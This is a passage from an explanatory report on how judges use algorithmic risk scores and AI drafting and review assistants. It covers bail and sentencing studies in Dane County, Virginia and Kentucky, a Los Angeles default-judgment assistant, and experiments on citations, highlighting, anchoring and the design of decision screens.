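Randomization gets round the problem if the aim is to compare the judge's decisions with and without the tool. Call defendants harmless if they would commit no new crime on a signature bond, and let *H* be their share of all defendants. Each harmless defendant received either a signature bond (share *S*) or cash bail (share *C*), so

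*H* = *S* + *C*

Nobody can observe *C*, the share of defendants who received cash bail unnecessarily. But because chance sorted the cases, *H* should be about the same in both halves of the trial. If *S* is higher in one half, *C* must be lower there by the same amount:

*C*(with PSA) − *C*(without PSA) = *S*(without PSA) − *S*(with PSA)

Court records contain everything on the right-hand side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half had 1,000 defendants and the judge gave signature bonds to 600 harmless people without the tool and 620 with it. The tool would have spared 20 harmless people from cash bail, although nobody could name them or count the harmless people who still received cash bail. The opposite error, releasing someone who commits a new crime, appears in the arrest records and needs no such calculation.

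The method works only if the judge's decision is the only way the recommendation affects defendants. If a judge told a man that a computer had rated him as dangerous, that might change how he behaved after release and make the comparison invalid. The method also counts a decision as correct if the prediction behind it is correct, so cash bail is correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, whether or not it prevented the offence.

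### Whether the recommendations made decisions more accurate

By this measure, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no evidence that the PSA helped the judge. There was no statistically significant change in the judge's overall error rate, the share of releases that led to a new crime, or the share of unnecessary cash bail. The result was the same for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. They also found no evidence that seeing the recommendations helped the judge decide correctly when to override them. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

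Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder because the PSA never decided a case. When the judge's decision matches the PSA's recommendation, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements matter. In the half of the trial without recommendations, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show what those people did. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended release, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. The researchers therefore calculated a range of possible results, using both halves of the trial to narrow it as much as they could.

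Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. Differences in the opposite error were generally not significant. They also reported in the preprint that the PSA alone had a higher overall error rate than the judge when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent offence.

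Whether the judge did better overall depends on how much each kind of error matters. The researchers combined the two errors into a single loss:

loss = share of releases followed by a new crime + *ℓ* × share of unnecessary cash bail

Both shares are proportions of all cases, and *ℓ* is the harm of one unnecessary cash bail relative to one release followed by a new crime. The judge clearly outperformed the PSA when *ℓ* was 1.78 or more. The comparison was inconclusive at lower values, and the PSA did not clearly outperform the judge at any value between 0.01 and 100. Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary cash bail therefore cannot conclude from these figures that either the judge or the PSA was better.

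The researchers also looked for a rule for when to show the judge a recommendation. The best one they found was to show it only when the defendant was flagged for violence and had relatively high scores for missing court and for a new arrest. This would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing it.

A language model did no better than the PSA. The researchers had Llama3, an open model, choose between cash bail and release from the PSA's inputs. It would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge in every group of defendants. But Llama3 had only those inputs, and newer models have long outperformed it, so this is weak evidence about what a current model could do with a full case file.

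All these results are interim and cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than the final analysis. The trial also tested only one tool in one county, so it cannot show how judges behave in general. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that showing judges a risk score will by itself improve their decisions.

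### Virginia judges and young offenders

Bail decisions depend largely on risk, but judges have other aims in sentencing. In Virginia, those aims seem to explain many of the refusals to follow a tool's recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that the state introduced in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. The state wanted to divert the 25 percent with the lowest risk to probation or another lighter punishment. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the judge received a cover sheet with the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked.

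Judges in Virginia followed the tool's recommendation of diversion in 44 percent of cases. The recommendation made diversion acceptable under the sentencing guidelines, but the ordinary sentence remained acceptable too. Judges could therefore refuse the recommendation without giving written reasons, which Virginia required only for sentences outside the guidelines.

The tick still had an effect. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who had almost the same scores but no recommendation. Defendants with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

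Age was a major reason judges departed from the score. The tool added 13 points for being under 30, compared with 9 for having served five or more terms in jail or prison as an adult. This makes sense as a prediction because young people reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are more impulsive and arguably less to blame. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23.

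The *Online Appendix* (2023) to Stevenson and Doleac's article gives a fuller comparison that holds constant the risk score, the guideline sentence, the judge and a second estimate of risk. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants did, and women's sentences were about 12 percent shorter than men's. Married and unemployed defendants also received somewhat shorter sentences. Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants did.

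A judge can defensibly override even an accurate risk score to be lenient toward a 19-year-old, but the longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend. Judges' freedom to refuse the tool's recommendation allowed both, and a court could not distinguish them by looking only at the overall override rate.

The researchers also tested whether judges were correcting the tool's predictions. They built a second risk estimate from a wider set of data and found no evidence that it explained the judges' departures. This weakens the idea that judges were spotting dangerous or harmless people whose scores were wrong, but it does not rule it out, because the data don't include what only the judge knew.

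Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that attributing all these choices to judges is a simplification. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence. When a judge approves a negotiated jail term, it counts as an override, even though the prosecutor may have made the important decision. Some courts also seem to have declined to use the tool. Only about 70 percent of apparently eligible defendants received a score, partly because the data don't show exactly who was eligible and partly because officials did not always complete the assessment.

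### What the Virginia score changed, and for how long

The published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports that the Virginia score led to no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration, although the state wanted both. The working paper shows how a recommendation can influence individual sentences without changing the total. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. Judges apparently treated the absence of a tick as a recommendation too, although the state had designed the tool only to make sentences lighter.

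This may explain why another analysis of Virginia's data is more favourable. *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (Tulane University, 2024) describes a Tulane researcher's study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, which found markedly less jail time when judges used the scores, but also signs of discrimination against Black offenders. Low-risk offenders could receive shorter sentences without overall incarceration falling if judges became harsher toward everyone else.

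Always following the tool would have had its own drawbacks. In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges did so, defendants under 23 became 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, compared with an actual increase of 4 points after the state introduced the tool. The tool was also a weak predictor, so judges who refused its recommendations often gave up very little information. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss, and a machine-learning model that the researchers built from more data reached only 0.591.

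Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find them useful. If judges became more complacent as they got used to the tool, one would expect them to use the scores more. However, two worksheets that are decades old are not much like a modern drafting system.

Virginia's judges also disagreed about the tool. In a statewide survey cited by Stevenson and Doleac, about half said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38 percent relied primarily on their own experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." A statewide average therefore combines judges who took the score seriously with judges who ignored it. In the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence, the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew by about four percentage points after the tool was introduced,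 although the statistical evidence for this increase is weak. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, attributes part of the problem to the lack of detailed rules about how judges should use risk information.

Virginia also introduced a separate tool for sex offenders, which the state allowed only to lengthen the recommended sentence, by raising the upper limit for people with higher scores. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score made leniency less politically risky for judges, who can face public anger if a rapist they treated leniently offends again. Several judges told the researchers that a low score could help them defend a lenient decision.

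A judge may therefore follow a recommendation without believing it is more accurate than their own view. Albright (2023) likewise concludes from research on bail recommendations in Kentucky that algorithms can change decisions by shifting incentives as well as by supplying information. If so, warning judges about automation bias would not remove all of a tool's influence, because judges sometimes defer for reasons other than trust in the tool.

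### The case that judges do not defer too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed these studies together with research from psychology, economics and computer science. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They rely heavily on the null result in Dane County, the frequency of overrides, and the decline in the Virginia score's influence. They think these findings should calm fears that such tools cause automation bias.

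Laboratory studies in the review had similar results. In one, people who saw an algorithm's advice about whether a defendant would reoffend changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases. In another, the advice made people more accurate than a control group but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. This looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance, since they could have done better by copying the advice. However, the participants were not judges deciding real cases and had much less to read than a judge does.

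The review also includes a meta-analysis of 22 field studies, which found that introducing risk tools was associated with small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomized trial deserves more weight. The risk often arose because the studies compared courts before and after a tool was introduced, when other things may also have changed.

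A simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, suggests that judges could also gain from a better tool. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on pretrial cases and found that judges had released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. Following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent or incarceration by up to 41.9 percent, though "crime" in that study mostly meant missed court dates. To deal with the selective labels problem, the researchers used differences in leniency between judges. Cases were assigned by chance, so the defendants a lenient judge released gave some indication of what those detained by a stricter judge would have done if released.

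These figures seem to contradict Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool on unnecessary bail, but the tools and the courts were different. The PSA is a short points table, while Kleinberg's model could learn complicated patterns. Simulations also assume that judges would follow the tool, which the field evidence gives little reason to expect. Stevenson and Doleac add that in such studies, judges' leniency toward young people may look like bad prediction. This objection applies less to the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, but a judge may still be reluctant to jail a teenager.

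Judges also differ in how well they choose which recommendations to reject. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that some judges' decisions were more accurate than the algorithm's recommendations. Forcing these judges to follow the algorithm would make their decisions less accurate, even if it would make most of their colleagues' decisions more accurate.

### Deference that an average can hide

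It is reasonable to conclude that judges do not over-rely on risk tools on average, but less certain that this holds in individual cases. Neither an agreement rate nor a small average effect shows how often judges followed a wrong recommendation when they would have decided correctly alone. In Dane County, the recommendations may have corrected judges in some cases and misled them in others. If these effects roughly balanced, accuracy would not change, which is what the researchers found.

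A small average effect can also hide a strong effect in close cases. Many bail decisions are easy, and a recommendation is unlikely to change them. If only one case in ten were close enough for the PSA to matter, a net shift of 5.6 percentage points across all cases would mean that the recommendation changed the result in more than half of the close ones. This is only an illustration, because the trial does not show how many cases were close. But defendants in close cases have the most to lose when a judge defers too easily.

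The Virginia cutoff gives some evidence about such cases. A one-point difference in the score barely helps predict whether somebody will reoffend, so a judge who used the score purely as evidence would have treated people just either side of the cutoff almost identically. But judges gave noticeably shorter sentences to those with a tick in the box. The tick also brought a lighter sentence within the guidelines, and the state monitored how often judges complied with them, so the data cannot show whether judges were deferring to the label or responding to the law.

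Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that they did not conduct a systematic review and that most of the research concerns a few tools in the United States. Most of those tools produce simple scores from facts the judge can already see, such as age and criminal record, so the judge has little reason to defer to them. A more accurate tool, or one that drew on information the judge had no time to read, might have far more influence, for better or worse.

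### Why drafts from language models may be different

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately left research on document generation and legal information retrieval out of their review, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover systems that draft rulings or answer legal questions, which are the tools courts are now adopting fastest.

A draft ruling will probably influence a judge more than a score does. A judge who receives a "4" for the risk of a new arrest still has to decide what to do about it and explain why. A draft already contains an outcome and reasons, and a judge who disagrees has to replace both. Errors may also be harder to notice, because a fluent draft can omit an inconvenient fact without a visible gap. These differences don't prove that judges will defer to drafts, but they make the Virginia and Dane County results a poor guide to whether judges will.

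Recent experiments have compared language models with professional judges, but they tested the models as substitutes for judges rather than as advisers. In *Judge AI*, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the law more closely than human judges did. The researchers' follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports that other leading models also tended to follow the law and disregard nonlegal factors. It then repeats a different experiment with a newer model, GPT-5. The human judges in that experiment had paid little attention to the law but had not been swayed by sympathy either.

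These comparisons suggest that a model that sticks closely to the rules will tend to recommend the strict legal answer in cases where an experienced judge might look for a way round it. A judge who deferred to the model would then reach a different result than they would have alone.

To measure such deference, researchers would have to randomize as the Dane County trial did, generating a draft for every case but showing it to the judge in only a random half. The other half would show how often judges reach the same result without the draft. Accuracy would be even harder to measure. Researchers can check whether a released defendant returned to court, but no later event shows whether a judge interpreted a contract correctly.

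## Presenting an output so that the judge can check it

A judge has to notice that an output is wrong before refusing it for that reason. Designers can affect whether the judge notices through their choices about what evidence to show on the screen, how to word the result, when to reveal it, and how the judge records a decision. The AI assistant for default judgments in Los Angeles is a useful example because its developers measured how often people caught its mistakes.

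### Errors in judgments the court had already granted

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, nobody points out the weaknesses in the plaintiff's case, so the court has to find them itself. Defendants in Los Angeles respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year.

To find out how many errors get through, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and tries to collect them. Three law students independently checked each file against seven legal requirements, and the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct.

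By this standard, the court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of the cases, for instance because the debt was too old to sue over. It should have reduced the amount in 10 percent, and 32 percent contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. If 4 percent is typical, the court wrongly grants more than a thousand of these judgments a year.

Lack of time probably explains much of this. Court staff have four minutes per case and a file has about 55 pages, so they have less than five seconds a page. The students took 14 minutes per case on average. Even they sometimes disagreed, most often about the date of the last payment, for which two reviewers gave different answers in about 12 percent of cases.

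### How the assistant finds and verifies quotations

The assistant converts the scanned file into text and stores it page by page. For each part of a legal requirement, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out the sentences and tables that relate to that part.

Because language models can misquote, another program searches the original file for each passage. It allows for small differences, such as spacing, and replaces the model's version with the exact text from the file. It discards any passage it cannot find. After this check, the model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. Worledge and colleagues chose this sequence because earlier research had found that it produced fewer unsupported claims than writing an answer and its citations together.

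For example, the assistant may report that the defendant last paid on 4 December 2022. Below this, it shows the sentence from the complaint that gives the date, with a link to its page. The reviewer then records their own answer.

This procedure makes an invented quotation very unlikely, but a real quotation can still mislead. Suppose the complaint gives one date of last payment and a bank statement forty pages later gives another. If the assistant doesn't retrieve the statement, the reviewer will see a genuine quotation supporting a wrong recommendation. Such failures were rare in the 20 cases the developers used to build the tool.

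### What law students caught and missed

To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. On average, students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, compared with about 88 percent for the others, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. Those with the assistant also spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement.

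The results varied by requirement. The table covers the five for which the files contained any defects, with 204 reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Accuracy without / with assistant | Defects found without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 32 | 78% / 88% | 91% / 97% |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 85% / 92% | 68% / 63% |
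| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% / 91% | 61% / 94% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% / 95% | 79% / 86% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 88% / 93% | 50% / 50% |

The assistant helped students most with finding excessive requests for money. Students without it found 11 of 18, and students with it found 17. Worledge and colleagues describe this as a difference of only one or two cases, but their percentages imply six. Accuracy on this requirement barely changed, because students with the assistant also rejected a few more requests that were valid. The assistant alone was right 93 percent of the time and students using it were right 91 percent of the time, so the students must have overruled some correct recommendations.

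The pattern was reversed for addresses. Students with the assistant found 12 of 19 defects, while those without it found 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Students with the assistant were still more accurate because they wrongly rejected about 9 valid addresses instead of about 25. Fewer wrong rejections save debt buyers trouble but don't help a defendant whose file contains a real defect.

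Both groups missed half of the defects in the record of ownership. These defects are serious because a company that cannot show it owns a debt should not win a judgment for it. The researchers note that checking proof of ownership takes more reasoning than checking the other requirements. Quotations may also work poorly here, because the assistant can quote a document that records a sale but has nothing to quote when a sale is missing from the chain.

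Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Across the requirements, they still accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that the other group had judged correctly. This over-reliance affected few cases, and the benefit of accepting correct recommendations outweighed it.

The students in the trial were new to these cases, while court staff have often handled hundreds. The students also had ten minutes, compared with four for staff, and both groups worked from a checklist that the court's standard procedure does not include and that may have improved their accuracy. The students without the assistant were therefore probably more thorough than court staff can be, so the assistant might help more in the courthouse than it did in the trial. But staff with four minutes might also read fewer of the quotations, and a four-hour session is too short to show whether people stop checking after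 several months.

### Why citations can help where explanations mislead

The assistant's designers relied on quotations because explanations alone have a poor record. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, and the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it. A citation instead directs the reader to material outside the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this ability in an experiment, described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of a set of questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct, and it gave reasons for both. They then showed 308 people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with or without explanations and links to sources.

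| What accompanied the answer | Accepted it when wrong | Accepted it when right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources alone helped them tell the two apart. (People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

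Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection that the sources gave against wrong answers. This is a concern for the Los Angeles assistant, which shows both sources and explanations. Its explanations are short and closely tied to the quotations, so they may do less harm, but the trial did not test a version without them.

Explanations can also expose an error to a careful reader. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when they contained contradictions like this, and 83.3 percent of the time when their explanations were consistent. A judge could likewise notice that the reasons in a draft ruling do not support its result, but only if the software supplies those reasons.

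Citations can help only people who read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. However, more careful people may simply have been more likely to open a source. Participants also spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with one minute when they did not.

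Unread citations may increase misplaced trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated the answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations for fewer than 10 percent of the answers that had them.

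A court should therefore make checking as quick as possible. Los Angeles staff have less than 20 seconds for each legal requirement, so they could not spend an extra minute opening a source for every one. Because the assistant prints the quotation beside the recommendation, a reviewer can compare the two at a glance and open the full page only if something looks odd.

### Highlights and summaries

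Another approach is to highlight the important passages in the original document. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, compared this with summaries in an experiment with 206 US law students. Each student read three complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some had a one-sentence AI summary, some AI highlighting, some both, and some neither.

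Students with highlighting alone finished in about 16 minutes, 30 percent less than the 22 minutes taken by students without AI. Summaries alone saved no time. Students with both aids were faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in every group, with no significant differences.

The same model produced the summaries and the highlighting. The darker the shading on a word, the more that word had influenced the summary. Readers with highlighting still had the whole complaint in front of them and were as likely as the others to scroll to the end. A judge who reads a highlighted document can come across an important sentence that the software failed to mark, but can't tell from a summary what it leaves out.

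The experiment was not a fair test of summaries in general. One summary said only that a defendant had given the plaintiff false information while trying to collect a debt, which could hardly help a student who had to find the state where a company had its address. The researchers collected their data in 2022, and current models can write much longer and more useful summaries.

The experiment also did not show whether highlighting helps people catch mistakes, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged good enough to publish. Of 100 complaints, 58 met that standard. The results support highlighting as a way to save time, but a court would still need to test what happens when the software highlights the wrong passages.

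### Forming a view before seeing the output

People tend to stay close to the first information they receive, a bias known as anchoring. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* warns judges not to become "anchored" to an AI response. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment with product reviews in which AI summaries influenced people most when shown before the reviews. An obvious remedy is for judges to record a provisional view before the software shows its output.

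*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately. The other eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses, which they could then revise.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who had recorded a first view before seeing its results agreed with it 65 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those who saw the results immediately. On the findings with the clearest correct answers, recording a first view made radiologists more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62 percent) but less accurate when it was right (94 percent against 96 percent). Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the AI was more accurate than either.

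Radiologists also rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5 percent of the cases where they and the AI had disagreed. A judge who records a first view may become anchored to it instead, and reject a correct output to stay consistent.

Experiments with mock criminal cases were less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability of guilt in three cases as low, medium or high. In one case, the supposed AI system's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the participants who rated that case before seeing the assessment, 66 percent were correct, compared with 37 percent of those who saw it first. But after the first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43 percent made the correct final decision. In the other group, 34 percent did, and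 the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting benefit from rating a case before seeing the assessment.

Few participants fully accepted the wrong assessment. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so and 58 gave the correct rating, so the remaining 67 chose "medium". They apparently gave the output less weight but did not ignore it. Giving a completely wrong output half its usual weight can still lead to a wrong decision.

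Estimates of the added time differ. The radiologists took a little over three minutes per X-ray on average in both groups, but their speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest delay. Fogliato and colleagues note that decisions took longer in earlier experiments with similar methods. Psychologists call such methods "cognitive forcing" because they make people stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. It mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and people tended to perform better with the systems they liked less. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much friction can also make people perform worse.

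Recording a first view makes most sense when the judge must study the case anyway, as in a bail hearing with a short file and a risk score. In the Los Angeles default cases, it would defeat much of the assistant's purpose, because reviewers would have to search all 55 pages before getting help with the search.

### A probability or a recommendation

A recommendation is quick to read and gives the judge something definite to override, while a probability leaves the judge to decide how much risk is acceptable.

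The wording can also affect how readily people follow a faulty system. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which clinicians and other people decided whether to call the police. They tended to follow a biased AI system when it recommended calling, but their decisions remained unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence. The clinicians still gave some weight to flags from an unbiased system, so the softer wording didn't make the output useless.

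Showing a probability does little good if a label beside it draws all the attention. The radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, plus a red triangle if it was at least 60 percent. Those who saw the results immediately reported 20 percent of the findings rated 55 to 59 percent, but 48 percent of those rated 60 to 65. Those who had first recorded their own view reported 25 and 40 percent, respectively. A few points of confidence can hardly justify such a large difference. The triangle seems to have worked much like the tick on Virginia's sentencing form, where defendants with almost identical scores received noticeably different sentences.

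A court that wants judges to use probabilities could therefore leave out the label, or at least show how close the case is to the cutoff. But each judge would then apply a personal cutoff, so similar defendants might be treated less consistently.

### Separate findings and blank decision fields

The Los Angeles assistant gives a recommendation on each part of each requirement instead of a single verdict on the request. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical argument for this kind of design. They treat a decision process as a computation that sometimes consults a human, and ask whether the human's answer can change the result.

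At one extreme is "trivial monitoring", in which a person can only accept the software's result or stop the process. In an "endpoint action", the software prompts the person once, and the response settles the result, as when a driver chooses among several suggested routes. In an "involved interaction", the software prompts the person more than once, and the responses can lead to different results. Involved interactions give people more chances to notice a mistake before it affects the outcome, but they also make the process less predictable and can make it harder to say who was responsible for the result.

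Separate findings also show the judge where to look. If the assistant's output were only "grant", a reviewer who doubted it would have to check every requirement, but a finding about the date of last payment directs the reviewer to a particular date. A request fails if any part of any requirement fails, so one mistake can decide the case. As a rough illustration, if the students' errors on the seven requirements were independent, students without the assistant would have judged all seven correctly in about 42 percent of cases. Students with it would have done so in about 63 percent, even though their average accuracy per requirement was 94 percent.

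This approach works better for checklists than for decisions that require weighing everything together. A sentencing judge could agree with each of ten findings and still think the resulting sentence is wrong.

The last design choice is what the decision field contains when the judge reaches it. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi rates the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and officials either confirm or modify the rating. They disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, according to research cited by Agudo and colleagues, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues suspect that the confirm button encourages agreement, since officials never have to state their own judgement. However, a second person must approve any change to a rating, which could discourage changes regardless of the screen's design. The experiments by Agudo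 and colleagues cannot show whether the button encourages agreement, because every participant used the same two buttons.

A prefilled field saves time when the output is right, but the judge can confirm it with one click without reading anything. If the field is blank, the judge must at least enter a result, though a hurried judge can still copy the software's answer.

A default can also mark a requirement as met when nobody has reviewed it. In the Los Angeles trial, the website marked any requirement that a student had not finished after ten minutes as "satisfied". The rule applied to both groups, but the students without the assistant worked more slowly. If they ran out of time more often, they never reached some of the defects they appeared to miss. In a real court, the same default would favour the debt buyer whenever staff ran out of time. Marking unfinished items "not reviewed" would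 avoid this and show the judge which parts of the file still needed checking.

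## Time, training and the cost of refusing

A judge who notices that an output is wrong may still accept it, because refusing means finding the time to work out another answer, which the judge may have to defend alone if it turns out badly. A court can ease some of these pressures, for instance by giving judges fewer cases, but it has much less influence over others, such as how voters react when a released defendant commits a crime.

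### How a recommendation shifts the blame

The public usually sees when a release goes wrong but not when a detention was unnecessary, so judges have a reason to be strict whatever they think of the defendant. A tool's recommendation to release weakens that reason, because a judge who follows it can share the blame with whoever designed the tool. But a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain is more exposed to blame than if there had been no tool.

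Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, expresses this as a comparison of two costs. In simplified notation, the judge releases the defendant without requiring money if

*p* × *B* < *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the probability that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested after release, and *B* is the blame the judge would face for it. *q* is the probability that a demand for money will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* is the burden on the judge of jailing him. Under the model's assumptions, nobody blames a judge who demanded money, even if the defendant pays and then reoffends.

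Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* × *D* is 1.5 and *B* is 10. The judge then releases anyone whose risk is below 15 percent. If a recommendation to release cuts *B* to 7, the limit rises to about 21 percent. A defendant with a 20 percent risk is now released, although the judge has learned nothing new about him.

The model provides a way to test whether recommendations work only by telling judges about risk. If they do, they should make no difference to judges who already know the risk.

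### Recommendations without new information in Kentucky

Kentucky came close to running this test by accident. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer telephones a judge and describes the person and the alleged offence. The judge sets bail within minutes. In early 2011 the officer could also mention the defendant's risk level from a checklist, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. The judge was not told the number of points.

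From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges chose the lenient option of requiring no money for 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. After it, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to high-risk defendants.

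Some of that rise could still have come from information about risk, because the law required officers to mention the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out. Albright therefore looked at the cutoff between 13 and 14 points, where defendants are nearly alike but only those with 13 or fewer get a recommendation.

Even there, a simple comparison would mislead. Defendants just above the line carry the label "high" instead of "moderate", and more of them have felony convictions. But both differences existed before the law too, so Albright could subtract them. The figures below show how much more common lenient decisions were just below the line than just above it:

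Before the law: label + convictions = 6.5 points

After the law: label + convictions + recommendation = 12.7 points

Recommendation alone = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

The subtraction fully isolates the effect of the recommendation only if judges heard the risk levels as often before the law as after it. To check this, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the law recommended release on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of decisions just above the cutoff were lenient, so the recommendation made leniency 30 to 40 percent more common in these marginal cases.

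A second check covered only people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could have learned almost nothing new about them from the label "low risk". The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

These results are good evidence that a recommendation affects judges' decisions beyond the information it provides, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it out of deference to the legislature's policy. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York, for example, repeatedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail did not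 fit the risk assessment. Albright also had less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise.

Kentucky's judges often refused the recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), following every recommendation would have raised the pretrial release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. By Albright's figures, judges required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. A recommendation can therefore have a large effect on close cases even where judges often refuse it. The effect in Kentucky cannot be due to paperwork, since refusing took only a few words.

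### Judges facing re-election

A visible mistake hurts a judge most shortly before an election. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who had to run in competitive partisan elections. Their appendix describes 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019 before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The tool recommended detention in 20 percent of hearings. Judges usually refused, and 67 percent of the defendants it recommended detaining went free before trial.

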